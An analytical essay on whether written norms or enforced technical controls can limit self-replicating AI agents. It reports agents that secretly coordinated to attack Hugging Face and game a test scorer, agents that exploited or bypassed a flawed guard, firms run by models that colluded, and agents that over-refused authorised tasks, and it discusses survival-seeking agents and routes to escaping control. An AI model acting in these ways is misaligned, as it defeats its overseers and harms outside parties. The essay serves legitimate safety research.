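The agents on Moltbook had little to gain from working together. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that shared a goal cooperated far more closely. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they began looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer.

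In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents found each other on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in.

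The agents developed a division of labour. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one. The agents also developed norms for sharing equipment, and used words such as HOLD, VETO, "owner" and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. The norms didn't always work, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

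Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them, and "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, "We should obey collective", which tried to delay and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

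The repeated game doesn't predict this. An agent near the end of its budget has almost no future trade to lose, so threats to its reputation should have had little effect. Part of the explanation is that the sacrifice was often small. Many agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, and recruiters used this as an argument. Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

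Agents with similar training and the same goal may therefore cooperate without reputations or sanctions, so a replicator's copies may be able to work together even if they can easily take new names. But the norms that kept the agents out of each other's way in the attack on Hugging Face protected nobody outside the group, and they made the attack more effective. Polite rules and a clear hierarchy among copies don't by themselves show that the copies are safe for anyone else.

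Because so many agents were involved, the three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. The broad findings are probably sound, since much of the information comes from the messages themselves, but the finer percentages are estimates.

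Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. It stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. No agreement among the agents helped end it.

### Red lines and company thresholds

Companies that develop AI meet the conditions for a lasting agreement much better than agents do. There are only a few at the frontier, they expect to deal with each other for years, and none can easily return under a new name. The difficulty is that the others might not notice a breach, or might not penalize it enough to outweigh the gain.

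Many people have proposed self-replication as a red line, something that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and business leaders endorsed, called for strict control of self-replicating AI. Later international statements listed replication among a few red lines. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated self-replication as a serious danger in their safety policies.

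The same paper showed how hard it is to agree on whether somebody has crossed the red line. In early 2025, people could reasonably have held either that AI had crossed it or that it was still some way off. OpenAI and Google had tested their models on separate parts of the replication process and reported that the models could do few of them. Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems on the whole process, with ten attempts each, and counted a success when a separate copy ran and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded, one of them with a model of only 14 billion parameters. However, the researchers had told the systems to replicate, and the target was a device the systems could already access, so they didn't have to break into or pay for anything.

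An agreement with such an unclear trigger is hard to enforce, because an accused company can choose the definition under which it is innocent. "No model should be able to replicate" and "nobody should release a replicating model" are also different rules. A developer can break the first by accident, by training a more capable model.

Company thresholds are meant to be more definite. A developer promises to apply certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But the developer writes the promise, judges whether its model has reached the threshold, and can change the text. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* listed replication with minimal human direction among the critical risks of model autonomy. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the categories with thresholds to a list of topics for further research.

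In February 2026, Anthropic changed a broader promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles an agent that lends only while its partner lends, and it's an understandable position for a company that doubts its rivals would stop. But if two evenly matched companies both adopt it, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if each would prefer that both did.

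### The White House accord

A joint agreement could in principle solve this, since each company's restraint would depend on the others'. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

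The auditors are the most promising part of the accord. In the lending example, a breach that others detect one time in ten has an expected loss of 1.8 credits, too little to deter a gain of 2. If auditors raised the detection rate to one in two, the expected loss would be 9. But this works only if detection leads to a loss, and the accord doesn't impose one. It is voluntary, and courts can't enforce it as they could the penalties in the proposed kill-switch bills. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that broke it might still lose customers, staff or political favour. Those losses could be large, but they depend on how other people react.

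The six signatories are all American. They include neither Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, nor the maker of GLM-5.2. Adding those companies would help with future models, but a person can still release a replicator built on an existing model without joining any agreement or giving their name.

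## Experiments that compare written rules with enforced ones

An accord between companies and a sentence in an instruction file both depend on voluntary compliance. In 2026, several researchers measured how much enforcement adds by giving AI agents the same task under a written rule and under a control outside the model. Enforcement usually prevented more violations, but one detailed prompt did as well as the best control and better than a badly designed one.

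### The POLIS delegation experiment

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the first experiments from POLIS, a research programme on rules for systems of AI agents. In the main experiment, an agent at an organisation called Alpha held a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it, either inside Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file could go to Beta only if the agent obtained approval, or if the file's terms allowed the agent to remove the sensitive parts first.

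Sending the file to Beta earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping the work inside Alpha earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, and the lower values made this simplest way to obey less attractive. The agent could take up to six actions. Ordinary software, with no model involved, carried them out and determined whether the agent had broken the rule.

Six office settings, four payoffs and four kinds of situation made 96 scenarios. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) went through all of them, which gave 384 episodes for each of six treatments:

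| Treatment | What the agent was told or the guard checked | Violations | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short prompt | A brief rule about sending files to other organisations | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed prompt | The full rule, including that relabelling or summarising a file doesn't lift its restriction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
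| Detailed prompt with the original permission | The full rule and the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard with an alterable record | Each action against the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard with the original record | Each action against the original permission and any genuine approval | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

With no rule, the violation rate rose from 0% when the internal route earned 10 points to 20.8% when it earned 2.

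All 22 violations under the guard with an alterable record occurred in situations where ordinary processing could change the file's current permission from forbidden to allowed. The original restriction still applied, but this guard didn't check it. DeepSeek accounted for 18 violations and Mistral for four. Nobody had told the agents to look for a loophole. The guard checked every action, but it failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, because the agent could alter the record the guard relied on.

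There were no violations with the detailed prompt and 22 with this guard, but this doesn't show that written rules work better than enforced ones, because the agents also received different information. The prompt included a warning that relabelling a file didn't lift its restriction. Agents with the guard read in its notice that it checked the current permission, which may have helped some of them find the gap. Abdullah X acknowledges this and plans to vary the information and the enforcement separately.

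### Why the two zeros differ

Agents with the detailed prompt never attempted a forbidden transfer. Agents under the guard that checked the original permission made such attempts in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked them all. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the task.

Without any rule, agents made forbidden transfers in 46 episodes, so they were apparently about as willing to attempt them with the guard in place. The guard's notice also stated that agents could choose another action after a refusal, so a failed attempt had little consequence.

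This difference would matter if the agent moved to a machine without the guard, where nothing would stop those attempts. The detailed prompt could still work there if the agent's harness loaded it. If the operator kept the guard but switched to a model that follows instructions less reliably, the guard would still block forbidden transfers, while the prompt might fail.

The prompt's success was also fragile. In a separate test with three equivalent wordings of each task, agents with the detailed prompt broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes, compared with 0% under the guard that checked the original permission. In the main experiment, agents whose prompt also included the original permission committed seven violations, even though they had more relevant information. This makes it hard to predict which version of such a prompt will work.

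Nor does a count of zero establish that the true rate is zero. If agents break a rule with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in 384 episodes is $(1-p)^{384}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/384} \approx 0.0078$$

The result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8% of episodes. Abdullah X uses another formula and gives an upper limit of 0.99%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the episodes were variations on a few situations and used only four models.

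Only the 51 episodes with an attempted violation tested whether the guard worked, and those numbers alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.7%. The guard's design is better evidence that it worked. It compared each transfer with a record that the agent couldn't change, and the software that counted violations applied the same rule, so the agent couldn't make the guard fail by choosing differently, though a bug could.

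Three additional models faced the situations where the rule and the payoff conflicted most. They did what the rule forbids in 40.3% of episodes when given no rule, in 13.9% under the guard with an alterable record, and in none under either the detailed prompt or the better guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the more capable models in the study, got past the guard with the alterable record in 25% of its episodes, so a more capable model may still bypass a faulty control.

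POLIS also tested the effect of telling agents about a limit. Four agents shared 100 units of computing, and software capped each request at 30 units. Among self-interested agents that needed fewer than 30, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the size of the cap was hidden, and seven were when it was visible. When agents were told to maximise the group's welfare, the count rose from two to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both counts to zero. The effect was small, but it suggests a use for norms alongside enforcement. An operator that caps an agent at ten copies could also tell it to run no more than it needs.

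### Fixed checks on commercial agents

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used existing tests of agents with narrow jobs. The agents changed airline bookings, operated a car's functions by voice, or handled medical records. Every agent had the full rules in its prompt. Some runs also had symbolic guardrails, ordinary program code that checks an action against a fixed rule. For example, before an agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer.

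| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

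With a more general set of tools, the medical agent broke enforceable rules in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with manipulative users. The full range without guardrails was 20% to 78%. The rate with guardrails had to be zero because the code rejected every action that would have broken one of these rules.

Hong and colleagues classed a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply information that a check needed, such as the customer's identity, so some of the unguarded runs classed as unsafe may not have involved a harmful action. The comparison between models is still informative. GPT-5 broke rules much less often than GPT-4o, but one airline run in five still included a violation that simple code could have prevented.

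The completion rate rose with guardrails in every test that measured it, despite the common worry that they make agents less useful. The airline improvements could be due to chance, since that test had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining the broken rule helps an agent try a safer approach. In POLIS, 44 agents finished their tasks after being blocked, which is consistent with this explanation.

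### Prompts that stop legitimate work

A cautious prompt can reduce violations by making an agent refuse nearly everything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested for this problem with 144 scenarios in staff administration and server management. In 120 of them, the agent should have paused because it lacked information, confirmation or permission. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything the agent needed and authorised the action.

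They compared agents with no policy on pausing, agents with a written policy, and agents whose tool calls went through runtime checks. The three percentages in each cell follow that order:

| Model | Stopped when it should have | Completed authorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 83%, 90% | 79%, 4%, 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 78%, 90% | 71%, 79%, 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 63%, 88% | 92%, 83%, 75% |
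| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69%, 76%, 91% | 25%, 4%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 76%, 90% | 29%, 8%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 82%, 91% | 46%, 63%, 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74%, 78%, 88% | 54%, 67%, 83% |

The written policy cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 19 of 24 to one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think models such as GPT-4o treated the policy as overriding the user's permission, so they kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Yet the same policy helped GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models complete more authorised tasks. A harness could therefore become much more or less cautious when it switches models, even if its written policy stays the same.

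The runtime checks had the best safety figures for every model, but each condition also had its own system prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Checks can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act, so they alone can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 18 authorised tasks with the checks and only six with no policy. The prompts may account for much of that difference. For Llama, the checks reduced completed tasks from 22 to 18.

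Fixed rules in code determined whether required information was missing, but a separate GPT-4o model judged whether the user had given permission. The agent couldn't skip that model's check, but its judgement could still be wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the ceiling of about 91% to runs in which the agent refused before it called a tool, so the checks never ran. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been harmless refusals.

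### Fines in a simulated market

Sanctions fall between a written rule alone and a control that makes the forbidden action impossible. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested them in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could both make the same two goods. They could keep prices high by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one good.

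In one set of runs, the firms had no rule against collusion, and in another, their prompts contained a written ban. In a third set, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion. It first issued warnings, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with those expected from firms acting independently. There were 90 runs of each kind:

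| | No rule | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 45 (50.0%) | 40 (44.4%) | 5 (5.6%) |

The written ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. With the ban, the collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of Grok-4 Fast firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms.

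The detailed prompt in POLIS probably worked so much better because it forbade a particular action and listed permitted alternatives, one of which lost only a point. In the market, two firms can drift into collusion through many choices that look innocent one at a time, and competing lowers their profit every round. A written limit on the number of copies resembles the POLIS rule, since starting a fourth copy is a definite act, while a rule against using too much of a shared network is more like the market's ban on collusion.

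Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

$p$ is the chance that the program detects and penalises collusion, $S$ is the size of the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. The lending agreement between agents had the same structure, except that an agent that cheated lost future trade instead of paying a fine.

A firm could still break the ban and pay a fine, as with trampling irrigation channels, but here the market software deducted the fine automatically. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so knowing the penalties was usually not enough to make firms comply.

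The improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest. The program looked for much the same signs of collusion that determined the score, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing fully. The researchers acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. They also chose the penalty settings in earlier trials on the same market. Total profits fell by 16%, but this doesn't show that firms competed more, because fines reduce profits even when prices stay high.

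### Which rules can become controls

A written rule can be compared with an enforced one only if someone can build a technical control that enforces it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, checked how often Claude Code already has such a control. A program extracted 4,661 possible rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model also classified each security rule by whether a built-in setting could enforce all of it without extra code.

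The model found no matching control for 726 of the 870 rules, and even this overestimated how many rules had one. When two security practitioners reviewed a sample and required the control to cover the full rule, only 4.4% of the rules had a match. A looser standard gave a match for 14.3%. The extraction missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so these percentages apply only to the rules it found.

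A developer can use a built-in setting to block a particular command, but the setting can't check whether a saved file contains a password or whether an agent is publishing software for an official release. The file doesn't show which rules Claude Code will enforce, and the wording of the rules gives little indication. By the model's generous count, 23% of rules with "never" had a matching control, as did 19% of those with "do not".

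Most of these rules aren't impossible to enforce, because Yan deliberately excluded controls that need new code. Other researchers drew the line elsewhere and got very different results:

| Study | Rules or checks examined | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 870 security rules for coding agents | Does a built-in setting already cover the whole rule? | 4.4% on the strict standard |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane* | 1,361 rules for coding agents | Can an operating system check it from commands, file access and connections? | 45% |
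| Hong and colleagues | 126 requirements for narrow commercial agents | Can a programmer enforce it with fixed code? | 74% |

Zheng and colleagues took their rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. They judged that 17% of the rules concerned only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it, and that 38% required a program to read file contents. Another 29% involved a single event, such as running a command. The remaining 16% depended on several events, as in "run tests before committing", where the control has to record whether the tests ran.

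Even a rule that software can observe may lack the details needed to enforce it. Of the 1,127 rules that left some trace in the system, only 26.4% included everything a control would need. To enforce "run tests before committing", for example, somebody has to specify which command runs the tests in that project.

ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details and then enforces the resulting rules in the core of the operating system, so they also cover programs that the agent starts indirectly. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken rules that someone else loaded before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%.

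This approach could suit some limits on replication. One rule that Zheng and colleagues class as enforceable prohibits sending data from a secrets file over the network. A rule against sending model weights off a machine has the same form. The control would have to track the data from the file through every program that handled it. It would work only on hosts that run ActPlane, and only if the replicator hadn't taken over the operating system.

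Translating written rules into code introduces new errors. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn the instruction files of 12 software projects into 788 checks. Of these, 93 still needed a model's judgement and could only issue warnings. People reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and found that about 83% were real. ContextCov also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. If a file says to use one package installer, ContextCov blocks the alternatives everywhere, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder.

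On 300 programming tasks, 88.3% of the final results were free of violations when agents received feedback from these checks, compared with 67.0% when they had only the instruction file. This comparison favours ContextCov, because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the results. The number of software faults fixed is more convincing evidence. Agents with the checks fixed 172 of the 300 faults, and agents with only the file fixed 159, so enforcement didn't make agents worse at fixing faults.

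A third group got its feedback from a language model and reportedly complied in only 50.3% of cases. This figure deserves little weight because it may not come from the executable checks. Both it and the average number of violations match the scores that the reviewing model gave the group's work.

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that fixed code couldn't enforce: a prescribed tone, a ban on invented information, some step-by-step procedures, and rules that need common sense. For example, an airline agent was not allowed to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could block compensation until the customer typed the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who asked for "some money back".

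Their 74% figure is probably too high for self-replicating software. The airline, car and medical agents had a short list of tools, so a programmer could work out in advance what could go wrong with each one. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found only five with checkable rules that applied across tasks, all for agents with narrow jobs. A program that can write its own code and rent its own servers has far more ways to act. A limit on something it can't avoid using, such as a paid server, is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden actions.

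### No test included replication

None of these experiments tested a program that could copy itself. In POLIS, one agent made all the decisions about the file, and the episode ended once it handed the file to a capable specialist. The market experiment had the same two firms throughout, and neither could escape a fine by starting again under a new name. Sharma designed ContextCov for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes, not for a program trying to escape its limits.

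The controls also covered every machine in each experiment. Under the better guard in POLIS, agents attempted a violation in about 13% of episodes. If only 70% of hosts had that guard and agents behaved the same way on every host, about 4% of episodes would end in a violation. The rate would be higher for a program that preferred unguarded hosts.

Researchers could compare written and enforced limits on a closed network. They could give an agent a written limit of three copies, enforce the limit on only some of the machines, and count the copies over several generations. They would also need to check how many copies still had the written rule.

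## Whether replication makes norms worthless

Without an experiment on programs that copy themselves, the case against norms rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Among many copies, some will break any norm.
2. One copy that breaks it can found a population.
3. Copies that ignore limits outgrow copies that respect them.
4. Enforced limits don't depend on what a copy chooses.

The conclusion is that only enforced limits count against a replicator.

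Dean Ball comes close to this view in *On the loose* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that the cost of running a model is the only thing about AI itself that prevents unlimited copying, and that people will have to devise most other limits. He doesn't think alignment (giving models the values people want them to have) can solve the problem, because nobody can impose it on every AI company.

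METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers agents that no human controls and finds no decisive barrier to their multiplying. METR calculated that a 5% share of the proceeds from one common type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. After talking to specialists, it also concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their hardware. However, the 5% was an assumption, and METR had no working example of a population of such agents.

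Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a norm can't guarantee that a replicator stays within bounds. A norm that eventually fails may still reduce the number of copies and the harm they do.

### Some copies will break any norm

Suppose each copy has a 99.9% chance of keeping a rule for as long as it runs, and the copies behave independently. With 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is

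$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each copy independently has a 99.9% chance of complying with a norm, the chance that at least one of 10,000 copies breaks it is over 99.99%. To keep that chance below 1% with 1,000 copies, each copy would need a compliance rate of about 99.999%.

But copies of one program aren't independent. If all 1,000 had the same input and always responded identically, there would be a 0.1% chance that all of them broke the rule, and otherwise none would. Real copies are partly independent, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy has its own history. If the copies behaved like 50 independent groups of 20, with each group acting as one, the chance of at least one breach would be about 5%.

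The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were a mixed case too. Over 90% of those already active on the message board quickly joined in, so their choices were probably not independent. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compared a swarm, a group of agents working together, to a beehive, which may be better viewed as "one single mind". But War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents refused to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

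Tests of single agents may not predict how often a group will comply, because one copy can pass its reasons for breaking a rule on to the others. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise argue that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, because safety will depend on the world the agents share.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that agents such as those in the Hugging Face attack act of their own volition. That may be right, but a copy that loses a rule during compaction can break it without volition.

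A norm that limits copying can also help keep the population small. If most copies follow it, there are fewer copies that could break it. With 20 copies that each have a 99.9% chance of complying, the chance of at least one breach is about 2%. It is safe to assume that some copy will break the norm when the population is large, but not when it is this small.

### From one breach to a population

Most breaches don't produce a population of copies. A copy that misleads a customer breaks a rule without gaining a new machine to run on. To found a population, it has to secure a machine, computing power and a model for its own copies before somebody stops it.

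None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face founded a population. Ball points out that they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain computing power elsewhere. The weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have cut the power. The attack is only weak evidence that founding a population is difficult, because the agents were trying to learn how a test's scorer worked and had little reason to copy themselves.

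Even a copy that starts children elsewhere may leave no lasting line of descendants. In the growth model for clean-ups, each copy produces new ones at a rate $b$, and defenders remove copies at a rate $d$. If $d$ is at least as large as $b$, the line always dies out in the end. If $b$ is larger, the line still dies out with probability $d/b$, because a few early removals can end it while it is small. If $k$ copies break away independently, the chance that at least one line survives is

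$$1 - \left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^k$$

With $b = 0.20$ and $d = 0.15$ a day, a single breakaway copy has a 25% chance of founding a lasting population, and ten breakaway copies have a 94% chance. A norm that reduced the number of breakaways from ten to one would therefore make a lasting population much less likely, even though it didn't prevent every breakaway.

A breakaway copy that rents its hosts also needs money. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's account of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving an agent with the same income about $32 for servers, tools, failed attempts and new copies. The two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income. But Qu and colleagues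 argue that an agent needn't earn steadily, because it could specialise in one profitable kind of work or run only when work is available.

Ball expects agents to compete so hard for online gig work that it pays them only enough to keep running, while crime sometimes pays much better. An agent earning that little can't pay for another copy of itself. If he is right, the agents that multiply will often be the ones that steal.

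### Selection among copies

Suppose one copy in 1,000 ignores a limit and its descendants double every three days, while the other 999 respect the limit and double every six. The two groups are equal in size when

$$2^{t/3} = 999 \times 2^{t/6}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 6\log_2 999 \approx 60 \text{ days}$$

After 60 days, half of all copies ignore the limit, and their share keeps growing.

This calculation assumes that children behave like their parents. Selection can favour a behaviour only if copies differ in it and pass on the difference, and exact copying produces few differences that can be inherited. If a copy breaks a rule because of a random choice of words, its children still receive the same weights and instruction file as every other copy, so each has a 99.9% chance of complying. Similarly, each new copy of the Morris worm had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, whatever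 its parent had done.

A copy that can edit its own instruction file can delete the limit, and its children then inherit the edited file and start without the limit. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, copies also left notes for their successors, which helped later copies succeed. A similar note could explain how to finish a job without waiting for permission.

A population can also lose a rule without selection. If copying accidentally drops the rule 1% of the time, and descendants never regain it, only about 60% of copies will still have it after 50 generations.

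Experiments provide some evidence that self-copying programs evolve. Hu and Rong describe Tierra and Avida, two closed computer simulations in which small programs copied themselves with random changes. The programs evolved new strategies, including parasitism, before they stopped producing anything fundamentally new.

Spore.fun also changed its AI agents' settings at random from parent to child, but there were only 13 descendants, so luck could easily have outweighed the effect of any differences in their settings. The experiment provides no evidence that selection favours AI agents that break rules.

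Ignoring a limit may not be an advantage. Selection favours the copies with the highest rate of births minus removals, and a copy that steals gives people a reason to look for it. Suppose the law-abiding population adds 12% a day in new copies and loses 2% to defenders, while the criminal population adds 23% and loses 15%. The law-abiding population then grows by 10% a day and the criminal one by 8%, so law-abiding copies become a larger share of the total.

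Ball proposes institutions that would encourage this. Every agent would have a permanent identifier. Agents without a human owner could trade legally if they obeyed the law, while criminal agents would lose their assets and their access to legitimate businesses. He thinks a complete ban would probably make matters worse, because agents that can't work legally would turn to crime.

Ball also considers tying identifiers to models, so that crimes by one copy would count against every copy of the same model. This would solve part of the problem of easily replaced names, since a copy couldn't escape its model's reputation by changing its name. But if one crime were enough to lose access, a model with 1,000 independent copies, each with a 99.9% chance of complying, would have a 63% chance of losing it. Ball agrees that the threshold would need to be much higher than one crime.

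With a threshold of five crimes, that chance drops to about 0.4%, but a model with 99% compliance would still lose access about 97% of the time. The scheme would distinguish quite well between the two models, provided that officials detected the crimes and knew which model had committed them. A criminal copy would have a strong incentive to lie about which model it was running.

### What enforcement depends on

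The best argument for enforcement is that each additional copy makes a breach of a norm more likely, while an enforced limit on a host with a working control holds however many copies try to break it. A prepaid balance, for example, still prevents overspending when a thousand copies attempt it, and the better guard in POLIS held against every attempt.

Hosts that use the same control share its bugs. If one copy of the software finds a way past the control on its own machine, it can send the method to copies on all the others. Enforcement can therefore fail on many hosts at once, much as identical copies can all break the same norm.

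A control also has to be present on enough hosts. Suppose a replicator picks hosts at random and a control keeps it off a share $c$ of them. Its birth rate falls from $b$ to $b(1-c)$, and the population stops growing when

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{d}{b}$$

If $b$ is 0.20 a day and defenders remove copies at 0.05 a day, the control has to cover 75% of hosts. If a norm also makes copies try to spread only half as often, $b$ falls to 0.10 and 50% coverage is enough. An imperfect norm can therefore also be valuable because it reduces the coverage the control needs. This advantage shrinks if selection removes the norm, or if copies learn to avoid the hosts with controls.

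Reaching either level of coverage depends on the choices of companies and governments. A company that installs a control may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments may similarly worry about falling behind. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can manage the risks of advanced AI misuse alone, including crises that autonomous agents trigger. It predicts that cooperation will require a deliberate diplomatic effort. If the two governments agreed to put controls in their chips, the controls wouldn't depend on the copy's choice, but the agreement would itself be a norm, since either government could stop complying.

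People can also use technical enforcement to protect an agent from control, as Spore.fun's developers did with TEEs. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "agentic sovereignty" to mean an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources when the infrastructure it runs on prevents people from overriding it. Such a system's limits on people are as real as a spending limit on an agent.

### What norms can still do

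Norms are most valuable on hosts that no control covers, because a model's trained values are copied with its weights. If a model has learned not to break into other people's devices, that training can still work in a copy nobody has found. Training doesn't guarantee that the copy will refuse, but the largest Qwen model refused in most of its runs in Palisade's tests.

Norms for operators can also prevent a replicator from arising. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, warned in a November 2026 report about "sovereign agents" that pursue their own survival. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian account of the report, Hayum thinks an agent might do this because somebody tells it to survive, because it has a task it can never finish, or because it concludes that staying in existence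 is the best way to do its job. Operators lose almost nothing by not giving agents survival goals or endless tasks, but an agent could still reach that conclusion during an ordinary task.

Norms are much less useful against people who want a replicator to spread. Ball has met people, some of them well-resourced, who told him they intended to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. They can choose a model that rarely refuses, or train it further to remove its refusals. Every copy then starts without the norm, so they don't have to wait for one copy in 1,000 to break it.

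Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. One reader replied that it was outrageous for people at AI companies to keep calling the danger inevitable. Qu and colleagues make the more limited claim that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence".

How well norms limit the number of copies may be a better test of their worth than whether they prevent every replicator. Other things being equal, a replicator with 50 copies is far less dangerous than one with five million. A norm that helps keep the number near 50 is therefore valuable even though a replicator exists. Technical enforcement should be judged by the same standard, since it can't prevent every replicator either.

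### The costs of wide enforcement

If governments and companies extended the controls to more machines, many of the owners would object. The controls might require knowing who rents each server and what it is running. On home computers, they would restrict or monitor what people do on their own property.

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how programs obtain computing power, and using checks that distinguish people from software. Ball would deny anonymous customers access to large-scale computing, but he wants people to keep the right to post anonymously on social media. His identification system could confirm that an account belonged to a human without revealing which one. This is a reasonable compromise for cloud services, but it does not cover replicators on home devices. Covering those would require much more intrusive monitoring.

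Wide enforcement also concentrates power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The directive effectively disabled both models for every customer. A government could use similar authority to stop a harness-based replicator that relied on one company's model, but doing so would also stop everyone else's work with that model. Chip licences would extend this power to models that people run themselves.

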